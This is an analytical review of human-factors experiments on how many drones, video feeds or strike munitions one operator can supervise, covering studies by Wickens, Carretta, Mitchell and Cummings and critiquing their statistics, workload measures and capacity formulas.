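Pilots with an autopilot and two drones found 79% of the bunkers, while pilots who steered a single drone by hand found 57%, even though steering should not have been demanding. The software held speed and altitude constant, and a drone on the right heading flew straight until the pilot turned it. With manual steering, the innermost of the three control loops was therefore automated and the middle one was not.

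Part of this gap comes from poor navigation. Baseline pilots, who steered by hand, strayed from the route by about 2.8 kilometers (root mean square) on legs of only 10 to 12 kilometers, so some bunkers never came into view. With one drone, 73% of the bunkers came into view, and the pilots found 76% of those. With two drones, they found only 52% of the bunkers that came into view. Among visible bunkers, pilots with an autopilot and two drones did about as well as those who steered one drone by hand, so the autopilot freed about as much attention as the second drone took up.

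The autopilot also gave pilots less to remember, because once they had typed in a drone's coordinates they no longer needed to keep its destination in mind. Baseline pilots called up the message again 2.9 times per leg with one drone and apparently about 4.2 times with two. (The published table gives 41.6 per leg for two drones, but this must be the total for ten legs, because the graph goes no higher than six.) In the autopilot group, the number rose only from 1.5 to about 1.9.

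The alarms had a narrower effect. With two drones, pilots who heard them noticed 98% of failures, in less than four seconds, because they did not have to be looking at the right gauge. They found no more bunkers than the baseline group, probably because checking the gauges had taken so little time. In an earlier experiment on the same simulator, pilots had often ignored the alarms while they inspected a target. This time they did not, which Wickens and colleagues attribute to the prizes of $10 and $5 they offered for the best scores in each group of six. That is plausible, but the two experiments may have differed in other ways.

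Baseline pilots took longer to do two jobs when both drones needed something at once than when the jobs came separately. They seem to have switched back and forth and lost time with each switch. Wickens and colleagues also argue that pilots hurried to finish the first job when the second came soon after it, because the first job took less time when the gap was shorter (r = 0.68). But a positive correlation would appear even if nobody hurried, because the analysis included only jobs that overlapped. Two jobs that start 60 seconds apart overlap only if the first takes more than 60 seconds, so longer gaps would go with longer first jobs.

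To estimate workload, the researchers scored each task for how much perception, thinking and physical response it required, then added up the scores of the tasks a pilot had to do at the same time. Across the six conditions, the totals correlated at 0.93 with the share of bunkers found. But a high correlation was likely with only six conditions and a second drone that raised the total and lowered detection in every group. The totals hardly predicted how quickly pilots noticed failures (a correlation of 0.18), because they did not account for the advantage of hearing an alarm over having to look for it.

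### Busy pilots with little recorded work

The experiment shows that utilization can be misleading when the main task is to keep looking. A baseline pilot with two drones took about 29 seconds to report on a building, 22 seconds to report on a bunker and 11 seconds to deal with a failure. Even if all three happened on every leg, they would take 62 seconds per drone, or 124 seconds for both. On a leg of five to eight minutes, that is a utilization of 26% to 41%, far below 70%, yet these pilots missed 60% of the bunkers.

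The figure leaves out steering, reading messages and, most importantly, searching. A pilot who is searching one drone's screen can't watch the other's, even if the search leads to no keystroke. If searching counted as work, a pilot with even one drone would be busy nearly all the time, and two drones would require more watching than one person can do. Other researchers later tested people with several videos at once, including Carretta, Patzek and colleagues in *Target Acquisition Involving Multiple Unmanned Air Vehicles* (2009).

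Whether two drones are too many for one pilot also depends on whether the aim is to find more bunkers in total or to miss fewer along each route. For every ten bunkers along each route, a baseline pilot found 5.7 with one drone and 8 out of 20 with two. The second drone raised the total, but two pilots with one drone each would have found 11.4. With the autopilot, one pilot found 9.2 with one drone and 15.8 with two, while two pilots would have found 18.4. An army short of pilots might accept that loss to cover more ground, but this would be a poor choice if enemies in a missed bunker could shoot at the troops who followed.

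Wickens and colleagues asked whether one operator could control two drones and answered with "a very qualified 'yes'". Pilots completed the basic mission but missed more of what was along the way, even though the autopilot never failed.

### Eight drones and the number of targets

Galster, Knott and Brown tested larger fleets in 2006, giving operators four, six or eight drones and varying the density of targets in the imagery. Operators could manage eight drones. The title of their paper, *Managing Multiple UAVs: Are We Asking the Right Questions?*, suggests they had doubts about looking for a maximum number of drones. In *Provocation*, Hancock, Mouloua and colleagues (2007) similarly questioned the search for the right ratio of operators to vehicles.

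A small calculation shows why density matters, and why eight drones can be less work than two. The numbers here are invented. Suppose that each drone sends a still image every two minutes. The operator needs 15 seconds for an image with targets in it and 5 seconds for an empty one, and spends another 2% of the time on each drone's route. With n drones,

utilization = n × (average seconds per image ÷ 120 + 0.02)

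If 20% of the images contain targets, the average image takes 7 seconds. If 80% do, it takes 13 seconds.

| Drones | Utilization with few targets | Utilization with many targets |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31% | 51% |
| 6 | 47% | 77% |
| 8 | 63% | 103% |

An operator is less busy supervising eight drones when there are few targets than six drones when there are many. At 103% utilization, the operator cannot keep up, and the queue grows until the mission ends. Assuming a threshold of 70%, an experiment that used only one target density could report a limit of eight drones or five, depending on the density, and either limit would be correct for the images it used.

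If the operator also has to steer, each drone might take up 40% of the operator's time for steering and watching its surroundings, instead of 2%. Two drones would then bring utilization to 92% even with few targets, compared with 63% for eight drones that follow their own routes. A third would bring it to 137%.

The Illinois pilots were in roughly this position, except that their targets were not held in a queue. An operator who is busy 92% of the time may still get through every still image eventually, as the cadets' accuracy with five drones suggests. Someone watching the ground pass below, however, must identify each target while it is in view, so the number of images per minute understates how demanding a moving picture is.

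## Air Force tests with several video feeds and up to sixteen munitions

Between 2006 and 2009, the US Air Force Research Laboratory tested how many videos one person can search at once. Carretta and colleagues describe three experiments in which people watched up to four videos from micro air vehicles, small drones that fly low and slowly, and another in which people assigned up to 16 munitions to targets. When participants watched real footage for a minute at a time, they found about as many targets with four videos as with one, but made more than three times as many false alarms. With five-minute videos, they missed a larger share of the targets when watching four.

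Nobody controlled a drone in the video experiments. The aircraft had either already flown or followed set routes, so participants performed only the outermost of the three control loops. A person who can handle four videos may therefore be able to supervise fewer than four drones.

### Real footage, one minute at a time

The first experiment had 24 participants, all civilian or military employees at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio. The footage came from a camera in the nose of a drone flying at 150 feet and 22 knots over open ground with roads, trees, buildings, tanks and a missile launcher. Participants watched one, two or four videos on one screen, and a second screen showed photographs of six targets. They clicked on any video in which they saw a target. As a secondary task, they counted the man-made objects that went by. After each trial, they rated their confidence in their decisions.

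Each participant completed eight trials with each number of videos. The experimenters did not tell participants that only half of the trials contained a target, so there were apparently four targets to find for each number of videos. Participants found about 75% of the targets, with no significant difference between numbers of videos, but false alarms rose significantly with the number of videos. The other figures in the table are calculated from these results, assuming a hit rate of exactly 75% throughout.

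| Videos | Targets found, out of 4 | False alarms in eight trials | False alarms per video | Share of reports that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.37 | 1.37 | 69% |
| 2 | 3 | 2.16 | 1.08 | 58% |
| 4 | 3 | 4.83 | 1.21 | 38% |

Operators had the same hit rate with four videos as with one, but a larger share of their reports were false. A study that counted only hits would have missed this difference. If a patrol had to check every report, it would visit four or five places to reach three real targets when the operator had watched one video, and nearly eight when the operator had watched four.

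It is less clear that the extra false alarms came from overloading the operator. Four videos showed four times as much ground with no more targets, so participants had more objects to mistake for a target. At the one-video rate, four people watching one video each would make about 5.5 false alarms between them, slightly more than one person watching all four, though they might make fewer in practice because each person's video would contain a target less often than in the one-video trials.

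However, participants had the same eight minutes of viewing time at each level, so with four videos they could give each one only about a quarter of their attention. Their average confidence fell from 3.80 with one video to 3.41 with four, on a five-point scale. If they really found the same share of targets with four videos, a single video must have left them with plenty of attention to spare. Carretta and colleagues were surprised by the steady hit rate and suggested that the task was too easy to show a difference, because the videos were short and contained few targets or other objects.

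The steady hit rate is also less certain than the rise in false alarms. At each level, 24 people looked for four targets each, for a total of 96 chances, so the margin of error around the 75% hit rate is about nine percentage points. The experiment could easily have missed a real drop of ten points. Participants could also click anywhere on a video, so a click meant for the wrong object may have counted as a hit if the same video contained a target.

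The photographs made the search easier than many real ones, because participants knew what they were looking for and could check at any time. The footage was poor, however. In another part of the session, participants gave short clips an average rating of 4.5 on a ten-level scale of how much detail an image reveals. At level 4 a viewer can tell a barn from a silo, and at level 6 a sedan from a station wagon. With footage like this, even a viewer with time to look closely might mistake one vehicle for another.

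### Five minutes over a simulated city

To make the task more demanding, the researchers next used five-minute videos of a simulated city. Each drone flew along roads past 250 parked vehicles, including ten targets, which were sport-utility vehicles with open tailgates. The 18 participants each watched one, two and four videos.

The experiment also tested automated target cueing, in which software marks possible targets for the operator to check, in this case by drawing the corners of a magenta square around each one. Six participants had no cueing, six had a more accurate version and six had a less accurate one. Both versions marked 11 vehicles in each video. The more accurate version marked nine of the ten targets and two of the 240 other vehicles, while the less accurate one marked six targets and five other vehicles.

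The table gives the share of targets that participants found and their workload on the NASA-TLX, which runs from 0 to 100.

| Measure | One video | Two videos | Four videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found without cueing | 97.5% | 96.7% | 91.5% |
| Targets found with 60% cueing | 97.5% | 96.7% | 89.6% |
| Targets found with 90% cueing | 97.5% | 94.6% | 91.3% |
| Workload without cueing | 7.6 | 18.0 | 54.9 |
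| Workload with 60% cueing | 8.3 | 20.3 | 59.7 |
| Workload with 90% cueing | 16.5 | 29.6 | 54.3 |

Across the three groups, the hit rate fell significantly, from 97.5% with one video to 90.8% with four. False alarms were rare, and their number did not depend on how many videos participants watched. This is the reverse of the result with real footage, probably because an open tailgate is easy to recognize in a clear, steady picture. Once participants looked at a vehicle, they could usually tell whether it was a target, so most of their errors probably came from not looking at a vehicle in time.

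With four videos, each trial had 40 targets and participants found about 36 of them. Four people watching one video each would have found 39. One operator therefore missed about three more targets than four operators would have, which might be acceptable if operators are scarce. But average workload rose from 11 with one video to 56 with four. Participants had to work much harder to keep up their performance for five minutes, and the experiment cannot show how well they would have done after an hour.

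Cueing had no significant effect on hits or workload, but participants had little need for it. Without help, they found 97.5% of the targets with one video and 91.5% with four, so even the better software missed more targets than they did. Carretta and colleagues concluded that they should have tested more beforehand to find a suitable level of difficulty.

With four videos, the poorer software marked 24 of the 40 targets and participants found about 36, so they must have found at least 12 of the 16 unmarked targets and did not simply follow the marks. The better software marked 36 targets and participants found between 36 and 37, which could mean that they relied on the marks or that they ignored them. To find out, the experimenters would have to count hits on marked and unmarked targets separately.

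Carretta and colleagues also point out that the marks were visible only on the videos, so participants still had to scan every video to see them. They suggest using sound or touch to direct an operator's attention instead. Two earlier Air Force studies, with infrared and radar images, likewise found that cueing made operators more confident but no more accurate.

These results don't rule out a useful effect when people need more help. With four videos and six people in each group, the margin of error for the difference between the better cueing and no cueing was about five percentage points. A benefit of nearly five points might have gone undetected, even though it would have eliminated more than half of the misses.

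### Smaller windows

In the third experiment, Plantz, Warfield and colleagues (*Multi-Aircraft Video*, 2008) tested whether smaller video windows would be adequate. The laboratory wanted to let operators replay what they had just seen, but four live videos and four replays would not fit on one monitor at full size. The researchers had noticed that the footage looked less jumpy in a small window, and thought that people might search it more easily because there was less area to scan.

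Sixteen participants watched five-minute videos of real footage, one or four at a time. The large windows measured 5 by 6¾ inches, and the small ones were about half as high and half as wide. This time, participants had to click on the target itself and say whether it was a truck, a sport-utility vehicle, a van or a shelter.

| Measure | One small video | One large video | Four small videos | Four large videos |
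|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 78% | 78% | 68% | 68% |
| False alarms | 1.37 | 1.43 | 3.25 | 1.87 |
| Workload | 45.0 | 41.7 | 55.2 | 54.4 |
| Confidence, out of 5 | 4.40 | 4.33 | 4.25 | 4.27 |

Window size made no difference to the share of targets found. With four videos, participants made significantly more false alarms in the small windows than in the large ones. This makes sense, because a vehicle in a small window has only a quarter as many pixels. But Plantz and colleagues made ten comparisons between window sizes, on five measures with one video and the same five with four, and one in ten can easily reach significance by chance. The result needs to be replicated before anyone uses it to choose a display.

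The drop from 78% with one video to 68% with four may not be due to divided attention, because the two conditions used different footage. Targets stayed in view for an average of 3.1 seconds in the single videos and 2.3 seconds in the sets of four. Plantz and colleagues therefore did not test the difference between one video and four.

How long a target stayed in view was the best predictor of whether participants found it, with a correlation of 0.53. Adding the target's size and the number of videos did not significantly improve the prediction. In the experiment with one-minute videos, the correlation with time in view was 0.70. Plantz and colleagues cite a model in which people almost never find a target if they have less than 0.8 seconds to search for it. Their chances rise steeply as search time increases to about three seconds, and slowly after that. Under that model, the shorter viewing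 times could account for much of the drop.

These figures come from only 49 targets, each shown in both window sizes. Sixteen years later, Guo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Determining Human Perceptual Envelope in Fixed Wing UAV Surveillance*, knew of no work that measured how hard it is to find and recognize targets in drone video, particularly at the extremes. An experiment that varies the number of videos needs such measurements, or it may compare easy footage with hard footage, as happened here.

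### When false alarms matter most

False alarms were a much smaller problem here than with the one-minute videos. Over the two trials with four videos, participants found about 20 of 29 targets and apparently made 2.6 false alarms, averaged across window sizes. Nearly nine in ten of their reports were therefore correct, compared with fewer than four in ten in the earlier experiment.

Much of the difference comes from the number of targets. Participants had 29 targets in ten minutes of viewing, compared with four in eight minutes. In a real search, an operator may watch for an hour before a target appears. At the false-alarm rate from the test with four one-minute videos, the operator would make about 36 false alarms in that hour, and at most one report would be correct. Operators would probably become more cautious after a while, but then they might miss the target.

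To reduce false alarms, Plantz and colleagues suggest that when an operator clicks on a suspected target, the display show a still image or short replay so the operator can confirm it. They acknowledge that this could delay reports and cause more misses. In the four-video footage, no target stayed in view for more than 5.1 seconds, so an operator who spent five seconds checking one report could completely miss a target in another video. With small windows, participants made about 23 reports in ten minutes. Checking each for five seconds would take 19% of their time.

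A second person could do the checking while the operator kept watching the live videos. Plantz and colleagues think more false alarms and small windows would then be acceptable. They recommend large windows if the person searching the videos also decides whether to attack, since nobody else would catch a mistake. If four videos require one person to search and another to check, the mission needs two people for those videos, so one operator is not really handling all four.

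### Four, eight and sixteen munitions

The last experiment, which Carretta, Warfield and Patzek (2009) also describe in *Manual and Cooperative Control Mission Management Methods for Wide Area Search Munitions*, simulated wide area search munitions, which combine a drone with a missile. Each munition flies over an area looking for targets, sends images to the operator and then attacks. The 12 participants examined still laser radar images showing each target from several sides. They compared these with reference pictures on a poster, judged whether the target was high or low priority, and assigned a munition to it.

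Participants did this task with 4, 8 and 16 munitions, both by hand and with a cooperative controller. When they worked by hand, they authorized each attack separately and the munition flew straight to its target. The controller coordinated the munitions so that they would all strike at about the same time. Each participant completed nine trials with each of the six combinations, 54 in all.

| Measure | By hand: 4 | By hand: 8 | By hand: 16 | Controller: 4 | Controller: 8 | Controller: 16 |
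|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority targets hit | 3.27 | 6.55 | 12.52 | 3.33 | 6.66 | 12.30 |
| Low-priority targets hit | 0.69 | 1.33 | 3.41 | 0.66 | 1.33 | 3.69 |
| Planning time | 39 s | 61 s | 105 s | 22 s | 36 s | 70 s |
| Time from authorization to last strike | 63 s | 66 s | 75 s | 117 s | 125 s | 148 s |
| Spread of strike times (standard deviation) | 10.2 s | 17.6 s | 27.4 s | 2.2 s | 1.5 s | 9.1 s |
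| Workload | 28.8 | 39.0 | 51.2 | 13.9 | 15.4 | 21.2 |

The number of high-priority targets hit did not differ significantly between control modes. When they had 16 munitions, participants hit slightly more low-priority targets using the controller than by hand. These differences were tiny because nearly every munition hit a target in every condition. In total, participants launched about 6,000 attacks and made only two false alarms.

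Accuracy was high, but participants viewed still images, could take their time, and had reference pictures beside the screen. The experiment shows that people can assign 16 munitions correctly when targets are easy to identify. It provides little evidence about how well they would identify targets in poor video or under time pressure.

The number of munitions affected planning time and workload. Planning by hand took 22 seconds longer with eight munitions than with four, and another 44 seconds longer with 16, or about 5.5 seconds per additional munition in both steps. Performance did not drop suddenly at 16, the number at which participants in the Tomahawk experiment did worse. But the Tomahawk operators had a chat window and urgent targets that arrived during the session, while these participants could take longer.

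In an operation, the number of munitions that one person can manage would depend on the time available. At the average speeds in the table, an operator with one minute to complete a plan could manage about seven munitions by hand or 13 with the controller. Some people would manage fewer. With 16 munitions, planning by hand took an average of 105 seconds, with a standard deviation of 51 seconds, so slower participants took far longer than average. With the controller, the standard deviation was 14 seconds.

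The controller reduced workload even more clearly. Participants rated 16 munitions with the controller as less work than 4 by hand. Going from 4 to 16 munitions added about 22 points to the workload rating by hand and 7 with the controller, a significant difference. An experiment that tested only one control mode would therefore have misrepresented how much work each additional munition adds.

But with 16 munitions, planning and executing the attack took longer with the controller, about 218 seconds compared with 180 by hand. Munitions under the controller waited until the participant had authorized every attack, and some then flew longer routes to arrive with the others. This brought the strikes much closer together, which matters if the first explosion would warn other targets to move or shoot back. If the targets can't respond, the closer timing may not justify the delay.

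Participants working by hand also could not set an arrival time or send a munition on a longer route, and several asked for such tools afterwards. The experiment therefore shows that people found it hard to coordinate strikes with this interface, but not how well they could do it with a better one.

The number of targets rose with the number of munitions, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. With 16 munitions, the controller had 16 sets of images to examine and 16 targets to classify. The controller may have spent most of the additional 5.5 seconds per munition looking at one more target. If so, supervising more munitions with the same number of targets would take little extra time. The targets were also closer together with eight munitions than with four, which Carretta and colleagues think may explain why the controller kept closest to the requested strike time with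 eight.

Testing 16 munitions with four targets, and four munitions with a series of 16 targets, would help to separate these effects. In the Tomahawk experiment, the number of targets did not increase with the number of missiles, so operators supervising the same number of vehicles did quite different work in the two experiments.

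## The four-drone strike experiment and its capacity estimates

In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) measured how long drones waited for an operator who was supervising four of them on a bombing mission. Most of the waiting happened because the operator had not noticed that a drone needed anything. Two of the researchers later used the results to estimate how many drones one person could supervise, and including the waiting lowered their estimates by 36% to 67%. Every participant supervised exactly four drones, so the experiment did not test whether people could manage the estimated numbers.

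### The mission and the four displays

The experiment took place at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a simulator called MAUVE. Of the 12 participants, nine were Air Force officers or officer trainees, and none had operational experience with drones. They trained for 90 to 120 minutes and then flew two 30-minute missions against enemy air defenses.

Each mission had 19 targets. The drones took off with a complete plan, and if nothing changed they would reach every target 30 seconds early. Each target had a 10-second period for arming the weapon, followed by a 20-second period for firing it. After some strikes, the drone stayed another 45 seconds to photograph the damage. Participants also answered questions in a chat window, which was their lowest priority.

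The plan changed 7 times in one mission and 13 times in the other. It changed when new targets or threat areas appeared, a drone broke down and had to return, or commanders called off a strike. In the mission with 13 changes, some came in groups of two or three within a minute.

Participants did not search any imagery. They had to keep track of which targets their orders still allowed them to attack, so the experiment tested only the step of identifying a permitted target. They did this with one of four displays:

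| Mode | What the display showed | Who armed and fired |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | A table of each drone's targets, deadlines and arrival times | The participant |
| Passive | The same information as a colored timeline | The participant |
| Active | The timeline, with busy periods highlighted and advice on which strikes to delay | The participant |
| Super active | The timeline, with up to 30 seconds' warning of each action | The computer, unless the participant vetoed it |

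The super active mode is management by exception. All 12 people flew both missions, but only three used each mode. With groups of three, a difference must be very large, about three standard deviations, for a comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and one unusual person can greatly shift a group's average. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, acknowledge that the small number of participants limits how far the results generalize. The comparison between the lighter and heavier missions is more reliable because it uses data from all 12 people on both missions.

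### Three kinds of waiting

Utilization, the measure behind the 70% threshold, measures how busy the operator is but not what happens to the drones. Mitchell and colleagues therefore measured wait time, which runs from when a vehicle needs attention until it is back on track, including any time the operator spends attending to it. For example, a drone was waiting if it circled a target after it was due to fire, or kept flying through a threat area. The researchers reconstructed each mission from mouse clicks, drone positions, screenshots and an observer's notes, and sorted the waits into three kinds.

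| Kind of wait | What the participant was doing | Mean per mission | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Working on the waiting drone | 81.5 s | 19–299 s |
| Queue | Finishing with another drone before turning to this one | 35.0 s | 0–182 s |
| Lost situation awareness | Unaware that the drone needed attention | 263.7 s | 10–831 s |

These are totals for a whole mission, although the 2008 article could suggest that a single interaction lasted 81.5 seconds. In an average mission, at least one drone was waiting unnoticed about 15% of the time. Interaction and queue waits were more frequent, but unnoticed waits typically lasted many times longer than interactions.

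Lost awareness made up 63% of all waiting in the lighter mission and 72% in the heavier one. This increase in share could be chance (p = 0.116), but the time lost this way clearly rose (p = 0.001). The queue's share of waiting rose from 5% to 11%. A queueing model like the one used earlier for the Tomahawk operators describes only jobs the operator knows about, so it would have left out most of the delay here.

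However, Mitchell and colleagues counted a wait as lost awareness whenever it fit neither of the other two kinds. In 2008, Cummings and Mitchell defined lost awareness more narrowly, as time when a drone had a problem and the participant was not doing any other task. The difference matters when an overloaded person gives up on a drone. One participant became confused about a drone's route and left it circling a target for over seven minutes while keeping two others on schedule. Under the broader rule, those minutes would count as lost awareness even if the participant had decided that the drone was no longer worth the effort.

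Lost-awareness wait had a correlation of −0.894 with the participants' performance score, but this is weaker evidence than it appears that the waiting hurt their performance. Part of the correlation is built into the two measures, because the researchers added a fixed 30 seconds of waiting for every missed target, and a missed target also earned no points. The calculation also treats 24 missions by 12 people as if 24 different people had flown them.

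### From wait time to a number of drones

Researchers who worked with ground robots had already proposed a formula for operator capacity, which they called fan-out (FO):

FO = NT/IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to bring it back up. While one vehicle works alone, the operator has time to attend to NT/IT others, and adding the first vehicle gives the total. Cummings and Mitchell put wait time (WT) into the denominator:

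FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

Here WT is the queue wait plus the lost-awareness wait. The interaction wait is already part of IT.

In an invented example, each drone works alone for 240 seconds and then needs 40 seconds of the operator's attention. The original formula gives 240/40 + 1 = 7 drones. If each drone also waits 40 seconds for the operator, the new formula gives 240/80 + 1 = 4, a drop of 43%. A wait of 29 seconds would give 4.5 drones, 36% below the original estimate, and a wait of 140 seconds would give 2.3, 67% below it.

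Those two percentages match the smallest and largest drops that Cummings and Mitchell calculated from the heavier mission. The drop was 36% under management by exception, where the computer fired for participants, so they could not forget to. The 67% drop was presumably in the active mode, where participants struggled most. Each drop is the difference between two formulas' estimates from the same mission data, not a loss of ability. The older formula assumes that no drone ever waits, so the drop is the amount by which it would overstate capacity if the newer one is right.

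Whether waiting time should be added to interaction time depends partly on the kind of wait. If the operator is idle while a drone waits unnoticed, that time is lost, and adding it makes sense. But during a queue wait the operator is working on another drone, and the formula already counts that work as interaction time, so adding the wait counts the same time twice. The effect should be small, because queue waits made up only about an eighth of the waiting time in the formula.

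A bigger problem is that wait time depends on the number of drones. With one drone there is no queue, and with eight the operator has more to overlook than with four. Waits measured with four drones strictly apply only to four. If the formula gives seven drones, they would probably wait longer than the four did, which makes the estimate too high. An estimate of two is too low, because two drones would probably wait less. Cummings and Mitchell say that they meant to set an upper limit, not to predict exactly how many vehicles a person could control. Estimates above four can serve as upper limits, but those below four may not.

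The simulation's speed also affects the result. It ran about four times faster than real time so that a strike lasting hours would fit into 30 minutes. Flying faster shortens the time a drone can be left alone, but people don't click or think any faster. In the example, neglect time at real speed would be 960 seconds, and with the same 40-second wait the limit would be 13 drones instead of 4. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the fast pace made up for the tasks being simpler than in a real strike. It may have made the workload more realistic, but there is no reason to expect the faster pace and simpler tasks to cancel out in the formula.

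They also conclude that however autonomous drones become, there will be a clear upper limit on how many one person can supervise, because people have to stay aware of what is happening. This is plausible, but the experiment used only one fleet size, so it cannot show how many drones an operator can supervise before performance becomes unacceptable. Unnoticed waiting was also lowest in the most automated mode, although the overall difference between modes was not significant (p = 0.144). More automation might therefore raise the limit considerably.

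Some participants reached their own limit in the heavier mission. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, describe two ways they coped. One participant concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to keep all four going, left one circling for nearly five minutes, sent another through a threat area and missed six targets. The researchers think that dropping some drones for a while is the better strategy. The two missions fit this view, but the second participant may have been in more trouble to begin with. In either case, someone assigned four drones may really be supervising two or three.

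### Fixation on the schedule

The researchers had expected the active mode to be among the best. It searched up to the next 15 minutes for periods when several drones would need the participant at once, highlighted them by dimming the rest of the timeline, and suggested which strike to delay. Scores were similar in all four modes in the lighter mission, but in the heavier one, participants in the active mode scored lowest, and significantly lower than those under management by exception (p = 0.032).

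To delay a strike, a participant had to ask permission. The program granted each request with a probability that depended on t, the number of seconds left before the deadline:

P = 1 − e^(−t/450)

A request made five minutes ahead had a 49% chance of success, and one made a minute ahead had a 12% chance. Participants did not know the formula for these chances, but the experimenters had told them that early requests were more likely to succeed. In the heavier mission, participants in the active mode averaged 27 requests, compared with 5 in the manual mode.

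Delaying one strike often caused a new conflict later, so participants always had something left to fix. The computer's predictions were much less reliable 15 minutes ahead than five minutes ahead, but Cummings and Mitchell found that busy participants treated them all as equally likely. Participants tried to perfect the whole schedule while the drones needed immediate attention. Many who had a timeline, in both the passive and active modes, rarely looked at the map and flew drones straight through threat areas. Some tried to fire at the time shown on the timeline, then found that the drone was circling the wrong target.

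Mitchell and colleagues also blame poor judgment of the odds, because participants kept asking until the last moment, when each request was unlikely to succeed. However, participants could ask as often as they liked. Someone who asked every ten seconds during the last two minutes would make 12 requests and, if the program decided each one independently, would have about an 82% chance of getting a delay. Persistence could therefore work quite well for that one target, but it would take two minutes of attention away from the other three drones.

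A second experiment suggests that the amount of information mattered more than the advice. Cummings, Brzezinski and Lee, in *The Impact of Intelligent Aiding for Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Schedule Management*, replaced the dimming with a dashed outline and gave some of 15 new participants a small diagram of the problems in each drone's schedule. Those participants could use the diagram to see what would happen if they delayed a strike. One version showed the consequences only for the drone whose strike was delayed, and another showed them for all four drones. People with the single-drone version scored significantly higher than those with no diagram, but people with the four-drone version did not.

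The four-drone version showed more of the relevant information, since delaying one strike could cause a conflict with another drone. But participants had to look at four diagrams to judge a single decision, and they switched the preview on and off about twice as often (18.2 times on average, versus 8.7). The size of the benefit is very uncertain because only around five people used each display. The result fits the first experiment, in which people also did badly when the display encouraged them to solve the whole schedule at once.

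### The best score and the wrong strikes

Participants under management by exception had the highest average score and the least total waiting, and the researchers rated their situation awareness highest. But they attacked targets that commanders had taken off the list. A red message and a sound announced each removal, and the participant then had to cancel the strike before the computer carried it out.

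Across all four modes, participants made eight wrong strikes, one in the lighter mission and seven in the heavier one, a significant difference (p = 0.034). This is partly because each person nominally had two chances to make this mistake in the lighter mission and three in the heavier one, but that would explain a ratio of only 1.5 to 1, rather than the actual 7 to 1.

The opening summary of the 2005 report calls these targets friendly, which suggests that participants bombed their own side, but the body describes them only as targets no longer on the orders. The summary also singles out management by exception for these errors, although the manual mode had the most. Management by exception had the second most, and the passive and active modes tied for the fewest.

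The differences between modes were tiny. The seven errors in the heavier mission could have split three, two, one and one, which would fit the ranking. Mitchell and colleagues also report that participants under management by exception correctly cancelled 13 attacks. Three people with five chances each had 15 chances, which would leave two wrong strikes. The statistical test found no sign of a difference between modes (p = 0.878), but with so few errors and so few people, it does not show that the modes are equally safe.

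Cummings and Mitchell suspect that automation bias kept participants from checking the computer's targets against the latest orders. Some evidence suggests that complacency was not the only cause. Participants used the veto button in only 5 of the 13 correct cancellations. In the others they apparently removed the target from the drone's plan, which required more steps and some understanding of the situation. Automation bias also cannot explain the errors in the manual mode, where participants had to give two deliberate commands, one to arm the weapon and one to fire it. Someone who missed or forgot the message could make the same mistake in either mode, but under management by exception a wrong strike required no command at all.

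The time allowed for a veto probably matters too. Mitchell and colleagues describe a 2004 study in which Ruff and colleagues varied this time for participants supervising four drones. Shorter limits increased workload and lowered performance. Participants usually carried out the computer's proposal themselves before the time ran out, so management by exception worked much like management by consent. In MAUVE, participants had up to 30 seconds to veto, but they also had three other drones to supervise.

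Management by exception could still score best because of how the researchers awarded points. Participants earned between 22.5 and 67.5 points for destroying a target, depending on its priority and difficulty, and up to 45 for photographing the damage. They lost 45 points for a wrong strike, which was the value of an average target and no more than they lost for bringing one drone home 45 seconds late. Roughly 1,000 points were available in a mission, so a participant who bombed one wrong target and did everything else perfectly would have scored around 955. The average score was 734.

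If the penalty for a wrong strike had been ten times as large, two wrong strikes in one mission would have lowered the average of a group of three by about 300 points instead of 30, which could easily have changed the ranking of the modes. The researchers chose the penalty, and no measurement could determine the right value. They acknowledge that bombing the wrong target is probably far worse than missing a target or a photograph.

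The high rating for situation awareness also needs careful interpretation. The researchers based it on events such as drones flying into threat areas, drones circling targets for too long, and missed targets. Because the computer did the firing in this mode, fewer drones would circle or miss their targets regardless of what the participant knew. The researchers also tested awareness with questions in the chat window, but they dropped the answers, which did not agree with the ratings. The scheduling paper reports what seem to be the same awareness results as if they came from the questions. Participants under management by exception answered chat messages about as slowly as those in the manual mode, so the automation did not clearly free up their attention.

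In the scheduling paper, Cummings and Mitchell suggest that management by exception may be unsuitable for releasing weapons, though it could suit reconnaissance, where an unwanted action does less harm. This advice is sensible given the harm a wrong strike can do, but the experiment provides little support for it. Management by exception had slightly more wrong strikes than the passive and active modes, but the manual mode, where participants also fired every weapon themselves, had the most. Mitchell and colleagues preferred the passive timeline, which had middling scores and few wrong strikes. That preference is also based on results from three people, and one or two more mistakes among them would have removed the advantage.

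## Experiments on utilization at high and low workload

Everyone in the strike experiment supervised four drones, so Cummings and Mitchell could not test their capacity formula on other fleet sizes. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, tested the formula on teams of two to eight simulated robots. Their participants gained nothing from having more than about six. But the formula's estimates depended on how many robots people had during the measurements, partly because people with few robots gave them more attention than they needed. Later experiments at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) measured utilization directly and found that people also created extra work for themselves, which makes any threshold based on utilization harder to interpret.

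### Two to eight robots in a maze

The 12 participants, mostly students, used ground robots to fetch objects from a maze. In each eight-minute session, they scored a point for every object they got out and lost a point for every robot still in the maze at the end. Everyone completed one session with each team size (two, four, six and eight robots), then repeated two of those sessions.

To fetch an object, the participant gave a robot a destination and the robot found its own way there. An indicator then showed that the robot needed help to pick the object up. The participant helped by finding a city on a map of the United States, which stood in for identifying the object in video or laser data, as a real operator might have to do. The participant then sent the robot to an exit.

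Finding a city takes time and attention, as inspecting an image does, but it differs from aerial target identification. The participants knew the city was on the map, so they never had to decide whether a target was present and could not raise a false alarm. The map also didn't change while they were busy elsewhere. The experiment therefore tested how many robots a person could keep usefully employed, not how accurately that person could identify targets.

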